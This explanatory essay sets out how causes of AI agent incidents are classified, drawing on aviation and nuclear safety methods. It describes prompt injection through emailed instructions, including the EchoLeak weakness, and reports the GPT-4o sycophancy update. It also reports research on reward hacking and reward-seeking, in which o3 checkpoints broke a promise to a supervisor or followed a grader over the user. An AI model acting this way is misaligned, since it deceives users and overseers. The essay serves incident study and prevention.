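# Classifying the causes of AI incidents as system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

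## What accident analysis is and what an AI agent consists of

Accident analysis is the study of why harmful events happen, done to prevent similar ones. Investigators gather evidence about an event, reconstruct what led up to it and look for conditions that someone could change. Airlines, hospitals and chemical plants have worked this way for decades. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI systems, particularly AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contains the best-developed proposal for agents, which sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Most of the vocabulary comes from older fields of safety work, where people still disagree about some of the terms.

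### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Ezell and colleagues take their two basic terms from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. Four kinds of harm count: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad enough to include psychological harm as harm to health, a company's financial loss as harm to property, and misuse as use.

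An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. For example, an agent's permission to delete a customer's records is a hazard if the agent doesn't need it, and deleting the records would be an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions when the OECD drew up a standard reporting format for its members.

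A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and organisations disagree about how to classify it. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts "near harm" events as incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Chemical safety has finer distinctions. Wood and Allford (2025), in *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, reserve "near miss" for cases in which a plant released energy or a dangerous substance, and a safeguard or luck prevented serious consequences. They use "potential accident" for an unsafe condition that someone stopped before any release.

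Two databases that define incidents differently will report different counts for the same year. Regardless of the definition, near misses are worth counting because whatever can cause a minor accident can also cause a major one. Mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Contributing factors and root causes

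ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, defines a contributing factor as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made an accident less likely or its consequences less severe. The definition appears in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. Identifying a contributing factor does not assign fault.

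*The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, a fact sheet from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, defines a root cause as a "fundamental, underlying, system-related reason" for an incident that points to a failure the employer can correct. OSHA's worksheet for employers, *Conduct Incident Investigations*, shows how an investigator can find one by asking "why?" about five times. In its example, a worker slips on an oily puddle in the utility room and sprains an ankle. The oil had seeped out of a compressor motor, and no one had noticed the leak because no one inspected the compressor regularly. The inspections had lapsed because management had cut the maintenance budget and told the maintenance staff to look after production equipment only. An investigator who stopped at the puddle would have someone mop it up and would tell the worker to be more careful,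 but the compressor would go on leaking.

The method doesn't fix the number of questions, though, so one could go on to ask why management cut the budget. In practice the root cause is the underlying cause at which an investigation stops, which tends to be something the employer can change. Many safety researchers distrust the term for this reason. In his handbook *The Field Guide*, Sidney Dekker denies that root causes exist and says that accidents result from several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn against "root cause seduction", in which believing in a single root cause gives investigators an illusion of control while the same accident keeps happening. IFALPA wants investigators to drop the word "causes" from their final reports, because journalists often read only the paragraph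 under that heading and conclude from it who is to blame. Several countries, including Australia and Brazil, already leave the word out.

OSHA is closer to these critics than its use of the term "root cause" suggests, since it tells employers to expect more than one. Everyone in the dispute worries that investigations will stop too early. OSHA gives the example of a plant where flammable material escaped several times from a relief valve system without catching fire. The employer investigated these near misses and blamed operator error. A later release ignited and killed multiple workers. Funding cuts had left the plant with poor maintenance and malfunctioning instruments, a danger that the operators could not have prevented.

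Dekker's wording is also stricter than ICAO's. Dekker requires a factor to be necessary, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it, whereas ICAO requires only that the factor raised the accident's probability or severity. ICAO's weaker test seems better for AI agents because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so an investigator may only be able to show that a condition made a failure more likely.

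### Three families of accident model

An accident model is a general picture of how accidents happen, and it determines how far back and in which direction an investigator looks. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (Bracco and Ivaldi, 2023) describes three families of accident model that followed one another over the last century. An investigator would explain the slip in the utility room differently under each.

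The oldest family of accident models treats an accident as a chain of events. In Herbert Heinrich's model from the 1930s, five dominoes fall in sequence: the worker's social background, a personal fault, an unsafe act, the accident and the injury. Removing any one domino prevents the injury. The five whys follow the same logic, but they trace the accident back to management rather than to the worker's character. Each answer about the slip is a link in the chain, and a routine inspection of the compressor would have broken it.

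Models of layered defence came next. Hazardous workplaces protect people with many safeguards, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident usually requires the holes in many slices to line up briefly. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier and may lie dormant for years.

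On this account the utility room had several defences: inspections, colleagues who report spills, someone to clean them up, and the worker's own caution. The budget cut was a latent condition, because it left a lasting hole in the inspections but hurt nobody until the compressor began to leak. A colleague who walked around the puddle without reporting it would have committed an active failure. The difference matters for prevention because Reason thought active failures were hard to foresee, while managers can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong. Restoring the inspections would help prevent future leaks as well as the one that repairing the compressor would fix.

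In the newest family of accident models, an accident is a loss of control in a whole system. Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson developed the main versions, and Leveson's, called STAMP, has its own method of investigation. Both treat safety as a result of how people, machines and organisations interact, so an accident can happen even when no component has failed. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) explains that decision-makers at each level of a system control the level below through instructions and learn about its condition through feedback. When either goes wrong, the system can drift out of its safe range.

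In the example, management directed the maintenance staff through the budget and the order to look after production equipment. That order also stopped the inspection reports from which management would have learned about the compressor. The maintenance staff did what they were supposed to do. An investigator of this school would ask how the people who set the budget could have learned that a machine was unsafe.

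Wong and Pawlicki divide accident models into only two families and group the Swiss cheese model with the domino model, because both trace a line from distant conditions to the injury. Bracco and Ivaldi keep the two apart but do not rank them. They think a linear model can suit a simple system, while a non-linear model handles complex interactions better but may not show the order of events well. The layered model also has a weakness. Wong and Pawlicki observe that when a back-up safeguard catches an error, staff rarely notice that the main safeguard missed it, so defences can decay while the record still shows no problem.

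### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a small system, and any of its parts can contribute to an incident. Its central part is a trained model, typically a language model. This is a neural network whose internal numbers developers have adjusted on a very large body of text until it predicts well how text continues. Developers then usually train the model further, using feedback from people or other AI models to make the kinds of output they judged better more likely.

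The trained model's behavior in a particular case depends on the text it receives. The developer provides the system prompt, which describes the agent's role and how it should behave. By default, this prompt accompanies every use of the agent through the developer's own interface. The user prompt is the user's request. The scaffolding is ordinary program code around the model that assembles its inputs, handles its outputs and connects it to tools. These tools let the agent act on the world and may include a browser, a coding environment, an email account or a bank account.

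Suppose a user asks an agent to find the electricity bill in a mailbox and pay it. The scaffolding combines the system prompt, the user's request and a description of the available tools into one input. The model writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then a request to search the mailbox. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the emails to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model writes a payment order, which the scaffolding passes to the bank. An investigator will want the reasoning trace because it may contain a false assumption or an openly stated plan, but Ezell and colleagues caution that the trace does not always match the process that produced the action.

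Outsiders can also influence the agent through the mailbox, using prompt injection. A prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction. In the example, the developer's instructions, the user's request and emails from strangers all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. If a stranger emails an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to some address, the agent may therefore follow it as if it came from the user.

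Researchers found a weakness of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. A malicious message with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it. In the OECD's terms, such a weakness is a hazard until it harms someone.

### The three categories of cause

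Ezell and colleagues adapted their scheme from methods for studying human error, such as aviation's HFACS. System factors are development or design choices that make an agent prone to incidents and stay the same in every use, such as scaffolding that doesn't screen incoming emails for hidden instructions. Contextual factors are conditions of a particular use, in the task, the tools or the information, that help trigger an incident, such as an email that contains hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts, such as mistaking a stranger's text for what the user wants. The term does not imply a human-like mind. Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds an error still has to identify the factors that led to it.

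Ezell and colleagues made the proposal because public records rarely show why an agent acted as it did. The main databases draw on news stories and voluntary submissions, which seldom include an agent's inputs, its reasoning trace or details of its design. The AI Incident Database, for instance, lists a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups under the technical cause "distributional bias". That label doesn't show whether the developer's instructions to human raters had skewed their feedback. Similarly, the public advisories on EchoLeak don't show whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults would probably need different repairs. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents have begun to appear, but when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not yet explained how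 a company should carry out a root cause analysis or what information it should use.

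## Where the three categories come from and why they are kept apart

Ezell and colleagues built their scheme from two older methods for studying human error. HFACS, which investigators use on aircraft accidents, supplied a chain of causes from distant decisions to the last mistake. IDHEAS, which the American nuclear regulator developed to estimate how likely control-room crews are to make mistakes, supplied a list of mental functions that can fail.

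### Four levels of failure in aviation

Human error contributes to an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of aircraft accidents. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) argued that blaming accidents on crew error explains as little as telling patients that they are "sick". They admired Reason's Swiss cheese model but found it hard to apply because it never defined the holes in the cheese. To define them, they studied more than 300 accidents in American naval aviation, and later refined their list with data from other military services and civilian authorities. By 2000, analysts had applied HFACS to about 1,000 military accidents.

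HFACS has four levels, and failures at one level make failures at the level below more likely. Shappell and Wiegmann give the example of a flying organisation that runs short of money.

Organisational influences are at the top. They cover the organisation's structure and culture, the procedures and schedules for daily work, and how senior managers allocate money, staff and equipment. In the example, management cuts training and flying hours.

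The next level down is unsafe supervision. A supervisor may give crews too little guidance, schedule flights that put them at unacceptable risk, leave a known problem uncorrected, or knowingly break the rules, for example by letting someone fly without a current licence. The supervisor in the example can only choose from pilots who have had too little practice, and sends two inexperienced ones into bad weather at night.

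Preconditions for unsafe acts concern the crew. Some are conditions, such as fatigue, overconfidence, illness or the limits of human night vision. Others are practices, such as poor coordination in the cockpit or turning up for duty without enough rest. The two pilots in the example communicate badly, partly because they have had little training in teamwork.

Unsafe acts are what the crew do, or fail to do, just before the accident. Shappell and Wiegmann divide them into errors and violations. An error is an action that doesn't achieve what the person intended, and there are three kinds:

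- Skill-based errors are lapses of attention or memory, or poor technique, in actions that need little conscious thought. A pilot might forget to lower the landing gear.
- Decision errors are plans that the pilot carries out as intended but that don't suit the situation, such as flying through a line of thunderstorms that the pilot could have gone around.
- Perceptual errors are wrong responses to misleading sights or sensations. At night, dark and featureless ground makes an aircraft seem higher than it is, and some pilots trust their eyes over their instruments and fly into the ground.

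HFACS classifies a pilot's illusion as a precondition and only the pilot's response to it as an error. Ezell and colleagues similarly separate the hidden instructions in an email from how the agent interprets them.

A violation is a wilful disregard of the rules. Routine violations are habits that the authorities tolerate, like driving at 64 miles an hour where the limit is 55. An investigator who finds one has to look further up the chain of authority for the people who aren't enforcing the rule. Exceptional violations, such as flying under a bridge, are very hard to predict because they aren't typical of the person and nobody condones them.

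An accident can have causes at more than one level, and an analyst can record them all. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew were busy with a burnt-out indicator light and nobody was watching the altitude. Shappell and Wiegmann cite this crash as an example of poor crew coordination, which is a precondition. They also call it a classic skill-based error when a crew fixates on a warning light and doesn't notice that the plane is descending.

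### Five functions from nuclear power

IDHEAS is used to predict human error, rather than to analyse past events as HFACS does. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) developed the version described in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute. It estimates the probability that a control-room crew will respond wrongly to a disturbance in a nuclear plant, so that the plant's overall risk assessment can include human failure. Results from earlier methods varied considerably with the method and the analyst.

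An analyst first describes the scenario and identifies the tasks that the crew must get right. For each task, the analyst picks the relevant failure modes from a fixed list, which includes "Key Alarm Not Attended To" and "Misinterpret Procedure". Every failure mode has a decision tree, whose branches represent conditions that make the failure more or less likely, such as the crew's training, the quality of the written procedures and the time available. Each path through the tree ends in a probability that a panel of experts estimated in advance. The analyst then combines these probabilities into one figure for the whole event.

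The method is based on five "macrocognitive functions", which its developers drew from a review of psychological research. These are the high-level mental activities that people need for a task in a real workplace, as opposed to a laboratory. Detection means noticing a signal, and understanding means making sense of it. Decision-making is planning a response, and action execution is carrying out the plan and monitoring its effect. Teamwork covers communication and coordination. For a crew member, failures of the five functions might be, in order, missing an alarm, mistaking it for a sensor fault, choosing the wrong procedure, turning the wrong valve and passing on the wrong reading to a colleague.

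Ezell and colleagues kept the first four functions, renamed detection "observation" and left out teamwork. Chang and Xing, who both work for the regulator, had already described a general version of IDHEAS with four functions. Leaving out teamwork matters more when several agents share a job. If one agent passes the wrong file to another, the analyst has to treat the mistake as one agent's faulty action or the other's faulty observation, because the scheme has no category for what went wrong between them.

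The functions also came from an unusually orderly setting. Xing and colleagues assume that trained crews respond to disturbances by following well-developed procedures, so an analyst can compare what a crew did with what the procedure required. They define a failure mode as what an outside observer would say went wrong, given what the crew should have been doing. Ezell and colleagues similarly restrict cognitive errors to observable flaws. But an agent that books travel or edits code often has no written procedure, so the investigator must first decide what it should have done.

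### The causal chain for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues arrange their three categories in a causal chain. System factors make an agent prone to incidents, contextual factors trigger a particular incident, and cognitive errors immediately precede the harm. Suppose a stranger's email tricks the bill-paying agent into forwarding its user's bank statements. The lack of email screening had put every user at risk from the start, but the agent made its mistake only after the email arrived.

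The order describes how close each cause is to the harm, but the causes may not occur in that order. An agent works in cycles, so an early error can change the conditions for its later steps. If it saves a wrong account number in its notes on Monday, that number is part of the information it uses on Tuesday.

The table compares the scheme with its two sources. Ezell and colleagues do not match the parts one by one, so the matches shown are partly interpretation, especially for preconditions.

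| Older method | Element | In the AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| HFACS | Chain from distant to immediate causes | Carried over |
| HFACS | Organisational influences | Dropped as a category |
| HFACS | Unsafe supervision | Dropped as a category |
| HFACS | Preconditions for unsafe acts | Changed: lasting features of the agent are system factors, and conditions of a particular use are contextual factors |
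| HFACS | Errors | Changed: cognitive errors, grouped by function |
| HFACS | Violations | Dropped as a category |
| IDHEAS | Detection | Carried over under the name "observation" |
| IDHEAS | Understanding, decision-making, action execution | Carried over |
| IDHEAS | Teamwork | Dropped |
| IDHEAS | Exclusion of malevolent behaviour | Dropped: pursuing an undesirable task counts as a cognitive error |
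| IDHEAS | Probabilities of error | Dropped: the categories suggest hypotheses about an incident |

The AI scheme's largest change to HFACS is at the top of the chain, where it starts with the design of the agent instead of the managers of an organisation. The analysis would therefore include a developer's decision to skip a safety test only through its effect on the product.

Ezell and colleagues also treat deliberate wrongdoing differently. HFACS puts violations in a separate branch, and Xing and colleagues exclude malevolent behaviour from their definition of human error. If an agent tries to manipulate a user into buying a product instead of finding one that meets the user's needs, Ezell and colleagues count this as a cognitive error, in the same broad category as overlooking a line in an email.

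Contextual factors describe the agent's surroundings, including the task, the tools and the information it receives. They extend beyond the HFACS level they most resemble, preconditions, which in the 2000 version describe only the crew's own state and practices.

### Whether each category leads to its own remedy

Ezell and colleagues argue that separating the categories is useful in practice because each draws attention to different corrective actions, which different parties can take. To counter prompt injection, for example, a developer can improve input screening, which addresses a system factor. Someone can also block the agent from websites known to carry malicious text, which addresses a contextual factor. The two measures complement each other, but an investigator who recorded only "prompt injection" might think of just one.

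Aviation offers a precedent. In January 1982 an airliner took off from Washington in icy conditions with too little thrust and crashed into the Potomac River. The captain had repeatedly dismissed the first officer's warnings that the engine instruments looked wrong. Blaming the captain, who died in the crash, would have done little to prevent another accident. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the pairing of the crew may have been equally responsible, because junior co-pilots struggle to challenge domineering captains. A scheduler can change how an airline pairs its crews. Shappell and Wiegmann acknowledge that the official report did not specifically address the pairing, which supports another reason for separate levels. Most investigations concentrate on the crew's actions and so find most of the causes there. A separate heading for supervision prompts investigators to examine that too.

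The argument is weaker for AI agents than for airlines, because the categories don't correspond as neatly to different people. In HFACS, pilots, supervisors and executives each have their own level. With an agent, the developer can often apply both system and contextual remedies. A list of blocked websites changes the agent's context, but if the developer writes the list into the scaffolding, it is also a design choice that applies to every use.

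Ezell and colleagues accept that the line between system and contextual factors can blur. Their example is a reward function, the scoring rule that training pushes a model to satisfy. The function is part of the system, yet it encodes a goal that comes from the task. If it rewards the wrong thing, developers could redesign the function or communicate the goals of the task more clearly. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy, or both. This advice is sensible, but it makes the argument partly circular, because an analyst who chooses the category with a remedy in mind can't then use the category to discover the remedy. Having two categories still reminds the analyst to consider the alternative.

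The argument for keeping the categories apart is weakest for cognitive errors, because they have no remedy of their own. An airline can retrain a pilot without changing the aircraft, but retraining a model changes the system, and giving it clearer instructions changes either the system prompt or the task. Identifying the error still helps with diagnosis, since the two possible faults behind EchoLeak would probably need different repairs.

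Records of how people responded to real incidents offer a partial test. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and sort them into 32 types, and this labelled 6,893 entries. Courts, police, governments or regulators took action in 34 to 45 per cent of the labelled entries, depending on the collection. Someone restricted, suspended or withdrew an AI system in 20 to 25 per cent. Explicit denials and similar defensive responses appeared in only 3 to 4 per cent.

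In several cases that Popchanovska and colleagues traced in detail, different parties applied different remedies, sometimes after very similar errors. In one New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and one lawyer promised not to use ChatGPT again without checking its output. No change to the AI tools appears in the records of this case or two similar ones. ChatGPT also invented the false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. This time the reported remedy was a change to the product, which began searching current news articles for information. The man also complained to the Norwegian data protection authority.

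The visible flaw in both incidents was a confident false statement, but that didn't determine the remedy. One response changed how people used the tool, and the other changed the tool itself. This supports Ezell and colleagues' view that an investigator shouldn't stop at the cognitive error.

In other cases, an outside authority puts pressure on the company that can change the product or its use, and the three categories have no obvious place for that authority. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline said it would update the chatbot. In Italy, the data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data in 2023,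 after a breach exposed conversations and payment information. OpenAI blocked access in the country and restored it after remedying several of the violations.

These records can't settle the stronger claim that system factors and contextual factors call for different kinds of remedy. Popchanovska and colleagues did not classify the causes of the incidents, so nobody can match causes to responses in their data. They also warn that companies seldom publicise internal fixes such as retraining, while lawsuits and fines attract reporters. The large share of legal action therefore partly reflects what makes the news. Some of the responses were only announcements, and the data don't show whether anyone carried them out or whether they worked. The evidence supports looking for several remedies in several places, but the link between each category and a particular remedy remains untested.

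### Two other ways of sorting causes

Analysts who classify cases in the AI Incident Database can rely only on public reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduces the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme for these analysts.

The analyst starts with the system's goal, such as translation, because reports nearly always reveal it. The analyst then retrieves earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. These cases and expert knowledge help the analyst infer which methods the system probably used, such as a particular kind of neural network. The goal and methods then suggest likely technical causes of failure, such as "concept drift", in which the patterns a model learned no longer hold because the world has changed.

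The analyst marks each label "known" when nearly certain that it applies, or "potential" when it is more likely than usual to apply. The analyst also links the label to passages in the report and explains the choice in a comment, so others can check the reasoning.

Pittaras and McGregor tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. On average, an incident received 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 technical causes, and 49 per cent of all the labels were "known". The share was probably lower for causes. If every goal was "known", only about 39 per cent of the labels for methods and causes were.

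Even a "known" label is a judgement about public reports. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records publicly documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Using earlier cases to label new ones adds another risk, because a mistaken guess about one translation system could influence the labels for the next.

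Ezell and colleagues' categories have no equivalent way to mark confidence, and adding one would improve them. In their account of EchoLeak, they write that Copilot "may have" failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's. A database that recorded only the category would lose this uncertainty unless it added a label such as "potential".

The MIT causal taxonomy is broader still. It belongs to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that contains more than 1,600 descriptions of AI risks, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. Its three fields record whether a human or an AI system causes the risk (entity), whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal (intent), and whether the risk arises before or after deployment (timing). Each field also has an option for cases that are unclear or don't fit.

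These fields suit a large collection of risks because an analyst can often fill them in from a short description. They also record intent, which distinguishes attacks from accidents. They are much less informative about a single incident. When the bill-paying agent sends bank statements to a stranger, an analyst could record a human cause, an intentional outcome and a time after deployment. That describes the attacker accurately but omits the lack of email screening, which the developer could have fixed before releasing the agent. An analyst who focused on the agent would record an AI cause and an unintentional outcome, which also omits the lack of screening.

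Broad labels can make accidents with different causes look the same. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) compares two collisions that involved the same autonomous vehicle and caused similar harm. One arose from unexpected braking and the other from a misidentified stop sign. Ezell and colleagues point out that a taxonomy with little room for context could give both accidents the same labels: a vehicle collision, physical injury and "distribution shift" (conditions unlike those in the vehicle's training data). The MIT fields would probably match as well, with an AI system as the cause, an unintended outcome and a time after deployment.

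In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the accidents differ in their contextual factors, which are the braking in one case and the stop sign in the other. They also differ in their cognitive errors, because the vehicle failed to detect the braking but failed to understand the sign. An engineer might respond to the first accident by improving how quickly the vehicle notices a change in traffic, and to the second by training it on more varied images of signs. The engineer could not choose between these responses from the label "distribution shift" alone, because it combines a fact about the system, the limits of its training data, with a fact about the surroundings at the time of the accident.

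However, the reliability of the finer labels depends on the evidence for them. A news report may establish that a car ran a stop sign without showing whether its software missed the sign (an error of observation) or detected it but misidentified it (an error of understanding). Only the vehicle's own records could show which error occurred.

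## System factors and contextual factors

A system factor is present in every use of an agent, so a single one can cause a whole class of incidents. A contextual factor is specific to a particular use, and its effects should stop when the task, tools or information change. Investigators can therefore test a suspected cause by keeping the system fixed and varying the context, or the reverse.

Ezell and colleagues count training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding as system factors. Their contextual factors are the definition of the task, the tools and the information. They don't consider the list of system factors complete, and they expect the most common ones to change over time.

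### Training and feedback data

Developers decide which text to train a model on, what to filter out and whose judgements to use as feedback. These decisions affect every use of the model because training adjusts the internal numbers that produce all its outputs.

The training data may be false or unrepresentative, or someone may have poisoned it by planting material to change the model's behaviour. It may also contain things the model shouldn't reproduce, such as personal details or information about designing biological weapons. The New York Times, for instance, found that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many of the newspaper's copyrighted articles because the training data had included them.

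Feedback can cause problems even when the data are accurate. Users may approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their approval can teach a model to flatter. If raters reward a model for refusing malicious requests, it may start to refuse harmless ones too.

Some of these suspicions are easy to test. If a model seems to have memorised an article, an investigator can enter the opening lines, compare the output with the original and then search the training data for the text. A suspicion about feedback is harder to test because feedback changes the whole model at once. The most direct test is to train another version without the suspect feedback and compare the two, but this is expensive and usually only the developer can do it.

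### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a failure of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates and what it thinks went wrong.

Each update starts from a model already trained on a large body of text. OpenAI first trains it to imitate good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI chooses the signals and their weights. It often tests many small changes separately before combining them in one model.

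The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

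A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one. Developers then add three signals that each score the flattering answer 4 points above the frank one. The frank answer still leads by 6 points with any one of them added, and by 2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, and training begins to favour it.

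Each of the three signals in this example is necessary for the failure, and they are sufficient only together, which is how Dekker describes the causes of accidents. Adding the signals to the old model one at a time would not produce the flattery. Removing any one of them from the new model would stop it, so an investigator who removed only the thumbs-up signal might wrongly conclude that this signal was the sole cause.

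OpenAI called its account an early assessment and reported no test of this kind. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

The checks before release did not measure flattery. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that may have skewed the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April, a decision it later called wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The model's answers became more balanced again, which suggests that something in the update caused the flattery but does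 not show which part.

### Learning methods

A learning method is the procedure that turns data and feedback into changes in a model. Examples include reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers can also edit selected internal numbers by hand to correct a particular fact or behaviour. Any of these methods can have side effects. Ezell and colleagues cite studies in which edits lowered a model's scores on several standard tests, and in which additional training made its wording less varied. The method also affects how much training text a model memorises.

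Another risk of reinforcement learning is that a model learns to aim for a high score instead of what the score was supposed to measure. One of the two versions of this problem that Meinke (2026) distinguishes in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* is reward hacking, which means taking actions that score highly but that the developers didn't intend. A model can do this without reasoning about scores at all. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models that trained in four games with built-in loopholes and often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

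A reward-seeking model works out what would score highly and acts on it. Such a model may still behave well. For example, it might notice that it could cheat on a software test and refrain only because the grader, the automated process that scores its work, would probably detect the cheating. An investigator watching it would see the same behaviour as in a model that was doing what its developers wanted.

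In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research devised a way to tell the two apart. They reasoned that a reward-seeking model should change its behaviour if its beliefs about what the grader rewards change.

They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. These came from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment had three steps:

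1. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and another party prefers the opposite style. The other party was ChatGPT-style users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a comparison, European law.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models respond to such preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
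3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each one used a given style.

The basic measure is a subtraction. For a style *f*, it is

gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the other party opposes it) − (rate of *f* when the grader opposes *f* and the other party prefers it).

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader, and a gap of zero means swapping the preferences made no difference. The documents had to set two parties against each other because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everyone else shared its preference. The researchers also did not state the grader's preference directly in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

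To check the method, researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while their preferences among the other parties changed less. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete the task without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 per cent of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

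Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, it raised the average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds that a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less. The smaller change matched the trainers' impression that this version had picked up the cheating only weakly.

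These results concern particular tasks and unfinished versions of o3, so they can't show how the released model behaves. Other models may not share the tendency. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 results, but an investigator shouldn't assume that reinforcement learning always produces a reward-seeker.

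A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start of training, enough variety can make it dominant by the end.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If developers spread 1,000 rounds of training over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind can help in about 100 rounds. With 100 kinds of task, it can help in only about 10. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000 rounds either way. To make such arguments more rigorous, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

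An incident can depend on both the learning method and the context. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Training had produced the tendency to follow the grader over the user, and the stray text triggered it. The agent's records would contain the text and the answer, but an investigator would have to compare checkpoints, which developers rarely publish, to find out when the tendency arose.

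### System prompts and the Grok incident

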